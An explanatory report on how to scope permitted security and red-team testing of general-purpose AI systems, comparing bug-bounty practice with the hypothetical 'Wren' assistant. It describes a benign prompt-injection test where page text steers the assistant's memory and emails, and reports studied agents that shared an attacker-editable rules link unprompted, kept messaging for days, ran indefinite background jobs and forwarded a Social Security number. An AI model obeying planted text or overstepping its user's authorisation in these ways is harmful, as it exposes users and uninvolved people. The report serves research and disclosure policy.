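# Defining the scope of permitted testing for general-purpose AI systems

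## What is a testing scope, and how is one drawn for ordinary software?

A testing scope is a written statement by the owner of computer systems that specifies which systems outsiders may examine for flaws, which kinds of flaw they may look for, and which methods they may use. Government agencies and software companies have published such statements for years, mostly for websites, apps and servers. Companies that offer general-purpose AI systems (products such as ChatGPT, built on a model that can do many kinds of task) now publish them too, and took most of the vocabulary from ordinary computer security.

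### Why testing needs permission

From the outside, a security test looks like a break-in. *Penetration Testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes such testing as often involving real attacks on real systems and data, with the same tools that attackers use. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), required US federal civilian agencies to publish rules for outside testers. It advises defenders to respond to suspicious traffic as usual, without trying to guess whether a tester or an attacker sent it.

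A tester differs from an intruder in having permission, and the law makes the same distinction, so good intentions alone are not enough. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017), prohibits obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. It also prohibits damaging a computer without authorisation, and it applies across borders if either the computer or the person is in the United States.

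Having no policy also harms the owner. According to CISA, when an agency has no policy, people who come across a flaw don't know where to report it, keep quiet because they fear a lawsuit, or hear nothing back and publish the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

A testing scope sets out where testers can work without asking first, and lets the owner keep them away from systems that are fragile or belong to someone else. Rules of engagement are broader, and usually also cover conduct, data handling, stopping and reporting. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines them as guidelines and constraints that both sides settle before a test starts and that give testers authority to carry out defined activities without further permission.

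A vulnerability disclosure policy publishes such rules for anyone to use. It gives testers an address for reports and some idea of when to expect an answer, and it gives the owner a chance to fix a flaw before it becomes public. CISA does not let federal agencies limit the permission to registered testers or US citizens. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of many digital products to have a disclosure policy from 11 December 2027, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*.

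A bug bounty pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. It can attract people who would not otherwise look, though CISA warns that it may also bring more low-quality reports. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, treats bounties as an optional addition to a disclosure policy.

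A legal safe harbour is the owner's promise not to take legal action against research that follows the rules. The joint guide's sample wording commits the owner to regard the research as authorised, to neither pursue nor recommend legal action, and to make the authorisation known if somebody else sues. HackerOne, a company that hosts disclosure and bounty programmes, notes that clear authorisation may also benefit the owner by helping to distinguish research from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws. Most AI products require an account, which the provider can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a technical safe harbour as well, which would protect good-faith researchers from having their accounts suspended. Good-faith researchers are, roughly, people who test to improve safety and take care to avoid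 harm.

### Permission, payment and the promise not to sue

A tester needs to know whether the owner allows the test, will pay for any findings, and will take the tester to court. These are separate questions, but owners often use the phrase "out of scope" in their policies for all three, so the reader has to guess which one they meant.

GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, a page from the code-hosting company's bounty rules, makes clear that floods of network traffic are neither allowed nor paid for. It is less clear about flaws that require local access to a machine, which it lists as "out of scope and ineligible for bounty". That phrase alone could mean that looking for such a flaw breaks a rule, or only that it earns nothing.

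Programme owners can easily separate permission to test a system from payment for reports about it. HackerOne's *Defining Scope* lets them mark a system as out of scope, which stops testers from submitting reports about it, or keep it in scope but mark it as ineligible for a bounty. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* suggests that agencies running a bounty tell readers that only a subset of the systems open to testing may qualify for payment.

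The legal promise to testers, called a safe harbour, is separate from the list of systems they may test. HackerOne lets programme owners adopt either of two safe harbours, one for conventional security research and one for AI research, and then displays a badge on the programme's page. Its instructions state, "Adopting a Safe Harbor does not change the program scopes." The AI badge therefore does not mean that all of the company's AI products are open for testing.

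The promise can also cover accidental findings outside the permitted scope. CISA accepts that someone may be acting in good faith if they report that a permitted system exposes data from an off-limits one, but not if they consciously decide to test an unlisted system. The bounty platform Intigriti similarly tells testers to report accidental finds, but not to expect a bounty or knowingly continue testing.

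Sources disagree about who should judge whether a tester acted in good faith. CISA's directive requires agencies to promise protection for research that "the agency concludes" was a good-faith effort to follow the policy. HackerOne argues that the organisation should not decide this alone or withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne's version gives testers stronger protection, because a promise is weaker when only the organisation that made it can interpret it.

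### A scope for a web shop

Take a small shop that sells shoes online. Its owner wants outsiders to look for flaws and writes a scope along the lines of CISA's template:

- Listed domains: the storefront, the customer account pages, and the programming interface that the shop's phone app uses.
- Excluded domains: the payment page, which a payment company runs; the help desk, which the shop rents from a software firm; and an old warehouse system that crashes under automated scanning. Anything not listed is also excluded.
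- Permitted methods: opening two test accounts, altering the requests that those accounts send, and using an exploit only as far as it takes to confirm that a flaw exists.
- Banned methods: flooding the site with traffic, tricking staff into giving up passwords, entering the premises, and changing or deleting other people's data.
- Stop conditions: once the tester has confirmed a flaw, or meets anyone's personal data, they stop, notify the shop at once and show the data to nobody else.

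Real policies look much like this. Honeycomb sells software-monitoring tools, and its *Bug Bounty Program* covers the company's application and programming interface but excludes its public website and documentation. The program also names the kinds of flaw that count, such as faults in login and access control.

A tester logs in to the shop, opens an invoice and changes the order number in the web address by one. A stranger's invoice appears, with a name and a home address. The tester stops there, because downloading more invoices would break the rules and prove nothing new. The tester then reports the affected page, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the likely harm. The table compares this case with some others, assuming that the shop pays only for flaws that expose data or money and forgives honest accidents.

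| What the tester does | Permitted? | Paid? | Has the shop promised not to sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the invoice flaw, stops and reports it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports that the storefront reveals its software version | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notices by accident that the help desk leaks messages, reports it and leaves it alone | No further testing | No | Yes |
| Sets out to probe the payment page | No | No | No |
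| Floods the storefront to show that it will fail | No | No | No |

A tester who takes "unpaid" to mean "forbidden" will never report the version number. It is worse to treat the safe harbour as permission to test anything, because the tester may then enter the payment company's servers, and the shop's promise does not bind that company.

Intigriti defends excluding some systems from scope because they are sensitive to testing, or because a product team that doesn't know about the programme should not have to cope with a barrage of attacks. In the 2026 joint guide, CISA and its partners instead advise suppliers to set the widest scope they can, because arbitrary boundaries do not constrain criminals. The two positions can be reconciled if exclusions are temporary. The 2020 directive let agencies start with a single system, made them add at least one more every 90 days, and required everything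 reachable from the internet to be in scope after two years. The shop has good reason to delay testing its warehouse system, but not to exclude it permanently, because an attacker can crash it too.

### Four assumptions behind the shop's scope

The shop's scope fits on one page because four things are true of the shop, or nearly true.

The owner of ordinary software can set the scope by listing assets. Domain names work well for this because a tester can check whether a domain is in scope before sending anything to it. HackerOne's *Asset Types* includes single domains, blocks of network addresses, and wildcards, which cover a whole family of addresses, including any the owner adds later. The Justice Department describes two ways to use such a list. The owner can list the assets that are open to testing and exclude all others, or list only the exclusions and allow testing of everything else.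 CISA's directive, however, also covers systems that agencies put on the internet unintentionally, which nobody can list in advance.

One party owns everything on the list. CISA's rule of thumb is to ask who would be responsible for fixing a vulnerability in the system. If the shoe shop's own staff would be, the system probably belongs in scope. If a vendor would be, the shop can include the system only with the vendor's authorisation. Vendors are responsible for fixing the shop's help desk and payment page, so the shop excludes those two domains.

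A fault is a departure from known correct behaviour. The Department of Justice defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can use to make software reach unintended data, interrupt its proper execution or perform incorrect actions that nobody authorised. The words "unintended", "proper" and "incorrect" only make sense if somebody knows what the software should do. Engineers call a definition of desired behaviour a specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word in this sense, and "verification" for showing that a system meets its specification. Even if the shop never wrote down that customers must not read each other's invoices, the tester, the shop and any judge would agree on that rule.

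The shop's engineers can reproduce the invoice flaw on demand, though some ordinary bugs appear only under rare timing conditions. CISA recommends that reports include the steps needed to reproduce the flaw. An engineer follows the steps and sees the stranger's invoice, then changes the code, follows them again and gets an error message. Triage (sorting reports by validity, severity and responsible owner) depends on the first repetition, and the second is the evidence that the fix worked.

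### The parts of an AI system, and who tests them

An AI provider's scope has to describe a different kind of product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews competing definitions and proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and their architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A system may also have filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model plan and use tools. Another company, the deployer, may build the system into its own product, such as a customer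 service chatbot.

The people who test these systems get permission in different ways. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, distinguishes first-party evaluation by the provider's own staff, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by independent researchers. Employers authorise in-house testers, while contractors have an agreement that can give them access to systems the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), however, uses "third-party" for outside auditors who work under contract with access to confidential information.

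In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The paper also reports early tensions over publishing the evaluators' findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts for embedded evaluators settle access rights, security and information handling, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection before the work begins.

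Independent researchers have no contract and usually nobody at the company to call, so the wording of the public policy matters most to them. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Longpre and colleagues see advantages in working from outside, because potential testers there far outnumber those inside the company, bring expertise it lacks, have no conflict of interest, and can respond quickly to a new problem.

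## Why is the boundary harder to draw around a general-purpose AI system?

The shoe shop's owner could list the shop's systems, owned most of them, knew how they should behave and could reproduce a reported flaw. The provider of a general-purpose AI system can't fully rely on any of this, as even a very small test shows.

### One harmless test, followed through seven parts

Suppose a company offers an assistant called Wren, which uses a language model to generate its replies. The company puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see, ahead of every conversation. An output filter checks replies before users see them, and a memory keeps notes about each user between conversations. Wren can also open web pages, connect to the user's email account, and use a task board that another company runs. It connects to the task board through the Model Context Protocol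 (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. The program at the task-board company's end is an MCP server.

A tester wants to know whether text on a web page can steer Wren. She publishes a page on her own website about an office picnic, with a list of jobs and a sentence asking AI assistants to put the word "marigold" at the top of any list they make. Then she asks Wren to read the page, add the jobs to her team's task board and email her the list.

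Wren's software joins the system prompt, the stored notes about the tester, and her request into one text and passes it to the model. The model generates a command to open the page. The software fetches the page and adds its contents, including the marigold sentence, to the same text. The model then generates a command to create tasks on the board, another to send the email, and a short reply for the screen.

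The reply on the screen is a plain list, but the email and the task board both have "marigold" at the top. The board automatically notifies four colleagues of the new entries. Wren also saves a note that the tester likes her lists to start with "marigold". A week later, the tester asks Wren to send a customer some delivery dates, and that list starts with "marigold" too.

| Part | Who owns or controls it | What the test touches | What the tester can see |
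|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wren's provider | Processes all the text in the test | Only the words and actions that come out |
| System prompt | Wren's provider | The model processes it together with her request | Nothing, unless the provider publishes it |
| Output filter | Wren's provider | Checks the reply on the screen, and perhaps the email | The final reply, but not whether the filter changed it |
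| Memory | The provider stores it; the notes are about the tester | Gains a note that affects later conversations | The note, if Wren lets users view their notes |
| Web browsing | The provider runs the browser; the tester owns this page | One visit to her page | The visit in her website's log, but not what text reached the model |
| Email connector | The provider runs the connector; an email company runs the mailbox | One email to herself and, a week later, one to a customer | The sent emails, but not the commands behind them |
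| MCP server | The task-board company | New tasks, and notifications to four colleagues | The tasks, but not the server's records |

The tester used her own accounts and her own page, and asked for nothing unusual. But her test left entries on another company's server, sent messages to four people who didn't know about the test, and showed a customer a stray word. If the scope lists only "Wren", she can't tell whether she had permission for any of that, and the provider cannot give permission on behalf of the email company or the task-board company.

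### Nobody can write down everything the assistant should do

It isn't obvious that Wren did anything wrong. The tester told it to read the page, and a page may well contain a sentence about how to lay out a list. But she never asked for the word, and a customer read it. In the shop, a stranger's invoice on the screen made it clear that something had gone wrong.

Some failures of an AI system are just as clear, such as emailing one user's messages to another. But no such rule covers most of its behaviour, because users can ask for anything they can put into words, and nobody can write down the right response to every request. Some providers instead publish partial specifications, called model specs, which set out principles and rules for how a model should behave.

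In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that model specifications don't settle. They generated more than 300,000 requests that put two reasonable values in conflict. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. A model can't easily follow the user's instructions and also be honest with the board. On more than 70,000 of the requests, most of the twelve leading models in the study gave substantially different answers.

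The researchers then gave three AI judges OpenAI's published spec and asked them whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. The three scored 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different readings of the same principles. The cases were deliberately hard, and testers also look for hard cases. The judges would presumably agree more often about everyday requests, and people might read the spec more consistently than models do.

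The judgement gets harder once the system can act. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. It counts a violation whenever an agent makes a change the user didn't authorise, such as replying to a customer's email or commenting on a related support ticket. On ambiguous tasks involving several tools, violation rates reached 62%. The paper acknowledges that such changes may look helpful, and another company might well advertise the same behaviour as initiative.

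A provider can narrow the problem by stating which outcomes it will treat as flaws, but someone will still have to judge borderline reports. The standard can also change independently of the product. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none ties its content policy to a particular model version.

### A finding needs a rate and a version

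The shop's tester got the same invoice each time she made the same change to the number in the web address, but Wren may write "marigold" in response to a prompt on Monday and leave it out when given the same prompt on Tuesday.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which ought to produce the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one model produced 80 different answers when given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

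The cause was that servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are nearly tied, this is enough to change which one ranks first, and all the text after it may then differ. The lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and got 1,000 identical answers. This slowed processing from 26 seconds to 42 in a trial with a smaller model. A provider could therefore offer testers repeatable runs of the model, but outsiders can't arrange this themselves.

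Without repeatable runs, the tester has to measure how often the flaw appears. Suppose the provider wants to hear about flaws that work half the time, but not about flaws that work one time in five. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Say the tester does five runs and treats three or more successes as "half the time". A flaw with a true rate of 20% gives three successes with a probability of 5.1%, four with 0.6% and five with 0.03%, so it passes by luck about 6% of the time. That sounds good, but a flaw with a true rate of 50% will fall short in half of all such tests. With enough runs, both errors become rare:

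| Runs | Successes needed to pass | A 20% flaw passes by luck | A 50% flaw falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 17% |
| 25 | 9 | 5% | 5% |

So it takes about 25 runs to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence. A tester who stops after ten runs with five successes still knows little about the true rate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. Telling 50% from 45% with the same error rates takes about 1,100 runs. This makes any rule with a fixed threshold, such as the 50% that OpenAI (2026) requires for some agent flaws, hard to apply when the true rate is close to the threshold.

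The formula also assumes that the runs don't affect each other. Wren's memory breaks this assumption, because after the first run it may contain a note about marigolds. The tester has to clear the memory and start a new conversation each time. Every repeat also has the same outside effects as the original test, so 25 runs put 25 lists on the task board and send her colleagues 100 notifications or more.

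A flaw that appears rarely can still do harm, because attackers can also repeat their attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes tests of an agent built on a 2024 model. Five kinds of hijacking attack worked 57% of the time on average, and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each independent attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. Since the average reached only 80%, some attacks probably had success rates close to zero, which an average over all five doesn't show.

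A rate also applies only to the version the tester measured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Most services showed no change, but a tester couldn't have known in advance which ones would change.

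Providers often don't tell testers when a system changes, though they could. All nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined give programmers dated or numbered model names, but none of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. A company can also change the filter, the system prompt or which model answers a request without changing the public name.

This makes it harder to confirm a fix. The shop's engineer repeated the tester's steps, got an error message and knew that the hole had closed. CAISI found that its agent's model had become much more resistant to known attacks, the best of which worked 11% of the time, but attacks that the testers developed specifically for the new model worked up to 81% of the time. If the marigold sentence stops working on Wren, a differently worded one may still work.

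### An outsider often can't tell which part failed

"Marigold" appeared in the email but not on the screen. The filter may have removed the word from the reply and may never check emails. The system prompt might instead call for plain lists in chat, or the model might have left the word out by chance. The tester can't see enough to know which explanation is right, so she can't tell the provider which part to fix or whether she has found one flaw or two.

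Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a product failed to answer, researchers couldn't tell whether a moderation check had caught the request, the model had declined it, or the interface had cut off the response. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had memory, email, chat and control of their own virtual computers. One agent repeatedly stopped in the middle of answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai, with the message "An unknown error occurred". The researchers blame interference by the model's Chinese provider, Moonshot AI. The pattern of subjects supports this explanation, but an ordinary crash could have produced the same message.

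Full records help to identify what caused a failure, but often they aren't enough. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave language models complete transcripts of failed tasks and asked which step was to blame. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, the best result for naming the responsible agent was 82%, but no model found the right step more than 39% of the time. Better models may improve on this, but *DoVer* (2025) re-examined transcripts from the same collection and found some that leave the cause ambiguous. *DoVer* tests a suspected cause by intervening in the system, which an outsider usually can't do.

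### Some flaws belong to no single part

In other cases, no part is broken. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. In one of them, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a newer method of encoding text, but the search component kept encoding queries with the old one. The search still returned documents, but they were irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent but wrong answers. Nobody investigated for nine days, until a user complained.

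In 51% of the incidents, the system passed all its health checks while producing wrong output. Detecting such a failure took 4.2 days on average, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. Paul and Nandy collected only incidents from systems with several parts, so their sample can't show how common these failures are among AI faults in general, but it does show that checking each part separately can miss them.

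Security flaws can arise in the same way. An agent that Shapira and colleagues studied refused a direct request for a Social Security number. When the researcher asked it to forward the whole email thread instead, it sent the thread with the number still included. Separate tests of the model and the email tool would have missed this flaw, because the model correctly refused the direct request and the tool correctly forwarded the email.

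Developers who took part in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) thought that building agents out of many models and tools made errors more frequent and more severe. Eight of the 35 raised the problem of who is accountable for what an agent does. These are impressions rather than measurements, but the developers can inspect their own systems.

Whoever writes the scope may not have a complete list of the system's parts when testing starts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that some agents select other agents to help them while a task is running, so an earlier assessment could not have included those helpers. The paper is about legal risk assessments, but a list of permitted systems has the same gap. Someone testing an AI system may learn which services took part only after the test, whereas the shop's tester could check a domain name before sending anything to it.

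### Text can act as an instruction wherever it goes

The marigold sentence is a harmless case of prompt injection, in which a system follows instructions in the material it is reading. Security engineers have dealt with similar problems for decades. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form field meant for data such as a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command.

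David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next token from a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications and one applicant has hidden a sentence telling it to approve them, the model receives both instructions as text in the same sequence. Developers can lower the attack's success rate by marking the untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight. But David C thinks they will probably never eliminate prompt injection as completely as programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

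A test input can therefore still have effects after the test ends. The model can leave part of the test anywhere it can write text, and that text may affect a model that later reads it. In Wren's case, the word stayed in memory and appeared in an email a week later.

Shapira and colleagues saw much larger effects. One person persuaded an agent to store a link to a rules document that the person could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. In another test, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they were still doing so at least nine days later. One agent had also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. In a third test, ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed the agents' email server.

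These agents had far fewer restrictions than most commercial products, and a commercial product's restrictions would probably have prevented some of what happened. The researchers could also rely on the agents' owners to measure the damage and shut things down. An outsider testing a public product has no such help, and a runaway process there would use up the provider's resources or another company's.

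### How this differs from ordinary cloud software

Several of these difficulties also arise with cloud software and differ only in degree. An order at the shoe shop may pass through dozens of programs that belong to different companies. Those programs change without notice, fail in combination and produce bugs that nobody can reproduce, yet companies manage to write scopes for them.

Failures between components are one of these. The incidents that Paul and Nandy collected include slow services that hold up everything else, endless retries and mismatched data formats, all of which cloud engineers know well. Some of the remedies are also old. In their test system, a circuit breaker, which cuts off a component that fails too often, reduced the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4. They had to adapt it because an AI component can return a bad answer without reporting an error.

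Version changes also distinguish general-purpose AI systems from other software mostly by degree. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software dependencies, which developers test and deliberately adopt one version at a time. The difference from a rented cloud service is smaller, because that can also change while customers are using it. Providers could largely fix the problem of changing versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate labels each model version with a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that it is the same version. Thinking Machines Lab showed that random variation is partly fixable too.

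The lack of a specification is only partly a new problem. Nobody has written down the correct results for every possible web search, so search companies have long had this problem. With a general-purpose assistant, it extends from one kind of output to nearly everything the product does, including actions such as sending an email.

Wren differs in kind from the shop's software because it mixes data and instructions. Programmers wrote the routes that an order number can take through the shop's software. Somebody with the source code could trace them, and an order number that triggered a new action would be a bug with a known type of fix. In Wren, the words help determine which tool runs next and what goes into it, so even with all the source code, a tester couldn't work out in advance everything that a given sentence would cause. This also makes Wren useful, because a user can ask in plain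 English for the picnic jobs to go on the task board.

The provider can still set outer limits with ordinary code. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model, such as reducing the system's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If the tester's copy of Wren has no email connector and no other way to send messages, text on a web page can't make it email a customer.

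## What counts as acceptable research on an AI system?

Companies that promise not to take legal action against testers usually limit the promise to good-faith research. Wren's tester meant no harm, but her test still sent a stray word to a customer, so a policy has to require more than good intentions. The two most relevant definitions of good-faith research are the US Justice Department's 2022 definition for computer security and HackerOne's January 2026 definition for AI, which closely follows it.

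The earlier definition comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, a press release about prosecutions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, though Krebs on Security notes that it is not a defence in court and does not protect researchers from private lawsuits.

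Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that HackerOne pressed the department to explain how the policy applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne then wrote the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which companies with programmes on its platform can adopt.

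### The two definitions, clause by clause

| Clause | U.S. Department of Justice | HackerOne |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Accessing a computer | Accessing or using an AI system |
| Purpose | "Solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability | To test, evaluate, investigate or correct a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" |
| Avoiding harm | The tester designs the work to avoid any harm to individuals or the public | The same |
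| Use of results | Mainly for the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of their users | Mainly for the security or safety of that AI system, or of its users |
| Examples of suspect conduct | Finding flaws in order to extort the owner | Withholding findings unless paid; needless damage; taking sensitive data; copying the system to build a competitor |

The purpose clause changed most. Under the Justice Department's wording, the tester must be looking for a security flaw. A jailbreak that gets an assistant to write hate speech may not count, because it gives the tester no access to anything. HackerOne's phrase "unintended outcome" covers both the jailbreak and the marigold test, whether or not a stray word counts as a flaw. The word "potential" protects a tester whose suspicion turns out to be wrong. Dropping "solely" makes it easier to include people with mixed motives,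 such as an academic who also wants a publication.

Testers may not know whether a result is an "unintended outcome," because providers write down only part of what they want from a model. Suppose a company deliberately tunes its assistant to recommend the company's own products. A tester who documents this behavior would have to argue that it is a "flaw," because the company intended it.

The harm clause is the same in both texts. It concerns how the tester designed the work, so an unforeseen accident doesn't automatically mean she acted in bad faith. Wren's tester could probably defend her first run, but it would be harder to defend another 25 once she knew that each one notified four colleagues. Neither definition lists the company among those the research must not harm, but IBM's safe harbour policy (2025) does, requiring testers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". A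 damaging news story arguably harms IBM, so including the company could count against an accurate but unwelcome study.

HackerOne's definition is narrower than the Justice Department's about how results may be used. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in one company's assistant that also works on four other companies' assistants, and she uses the result mainly to warn those four. She is promoting the safety of a class of services, which the department's wording allows, but it is less clear that she is promoting the safety of "the AI system" she tested, as HackerOne's wording requires. Both definitions also mention only a system's users. A recruiter who screens applicants with an AI system is a user, but the applicants aren't, even though a study of hiring bias would be trying to protect them.

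Payment itself isn't a problem under the list of suspect conduct, since bug bounties pay testers. But a tester who keeps a flaw secret until the company pays leaves users exposed, which is close to the extortion in the Justice Department's example. The item about competitors protects the provider's business rather than the public. Under HackerOne's wording, copying a system is suspect when the aim is a competing product, so an academic who trains a small imitation model to study jailbreaks should be safe. The position of a researcher employed by a rival AI company is less clear.

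A company that adopts HackerOne's statement promises to exempt good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and usage rules. It also promises not to sue or report the tester, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues, the company will, on request, state that the research was in good faith. The promises cover only the company's own systems, and only research that the tester reports while the programme is active. Read literally, they don't protect someone who finds nothing and files no report, even though she was looking for a "potential" flaw.

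### The usual conduct rules

Most policies turn these general clauses into specific rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, IBM's policy and the rules that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 share most of these rules. Anthropic's policy covers technical flaws in its websites and apps, not jailbreaks, but the reasons behind its rules apply to both.

**Researchers should use their own accounts.** Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise anyone else's account. Other account holders haven't agreed to the test, and they may lose their privacy or access to their own data. The shoe shop's tester could have proved the same flaw without seeing a stranger's address by placing an order from a second account of her own and opening that invoice from her first account.

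**Testers should exploit a flaw only as much as needed to prove it.** IBM allows testers to use an exploit only to confirm that a vulnerability exists, and bans them from setting up lasting access or moving on to other systems. Exploiting a proven flaw further adds risk, and the company learns little from it. A single success proves much less with an AI system, so testers may need a few dozen runs to prove a flaw. A provider that wants success rates should say that it permits repeated runs.

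One rule is that testers should take no data, because any copy on a tester's computer can leak and a company may have to treat the copying as a data breach. IBM's policy therefore adds that research within its rules is not a breach. The rule against taking data is hard to apply to AI systems because the output is often the evidence. If a model recites a stranger's phone number from its training data, the tester can hardly report the flaw without recording the reply. Anthropic asks for supporting material such as logs and screenshots, but also forbids testers to retain any data they collect. A tester can comply with both by sending the record with the report and then deleting her copy, as the rules from Longpre and colleagues would require.

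IBM requires testers to stop as soon as they encounter personal information, financial information or anyone's trade secrets, and to notify the company immediately. The company can then fix the flaw and find out whom it affected. Stopping is easy when a tester types each request herself, but it may be impossible if she has started an agent that keeps running or planted a note in an assistant's memory. She should therefore work out how to undo a test before starting it.

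Acceptable research includes coordinating publication with the company, which needs time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Policies differ on when researchers may publish. Longpre and colleagues propose keeping the flaw secret for an agreed period after it is reported, usually 90 days. IBM recommends waiting until at least 30 days after a fix is available. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for written notice from the company.

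When the disclosure period starts matters more for AI systems than for web shops. A 90-day period that starts with the report will end even if the company does nothing, but one that starts with the fix may never begin, because a provider may make a prompt injection succeed less often without ever stopping it completely. A provider could solve this by setting a publication deadline in advance, with the option of agreeing to extend it.

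### Outputs that are illegal to produce at all

In the United States, it is illegal to intentionally generate child sexual abuse material with an AI model, even to test the model's safeguards. A provider can waive its own terms, but it can't authorise a crime. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company's safe harbour protects researchers only from civil claims.

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes what US law allows different groups to do with child sexual abuse material. Reporting hotlines may hold it, but they may not generate it or test whether a model can. AI developers may use digital fingerprints of known images to detect copies, but with narrow exceptions they may not possess the images. Only law enforcement may generate the material to assess a model, but it might lack the money or expertise.

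Developers therefore either avoid this kind of testing or use harmless stand-ins. Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blonde people and of people wearing glasses, and the models could then generate blonde people wearing glasses without having seen any examples. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might similarly combine the two to generate child sexual abuse material. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports a similar preliminary result from Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and her colleagues. They filtered out about 94% of the images of children from a model's training data, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

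These experiments are good evidence that filtering the training data isn't enough. But they can't show whether a particular product's safeguards would stop a real offender, which is what its provider most needs to know.

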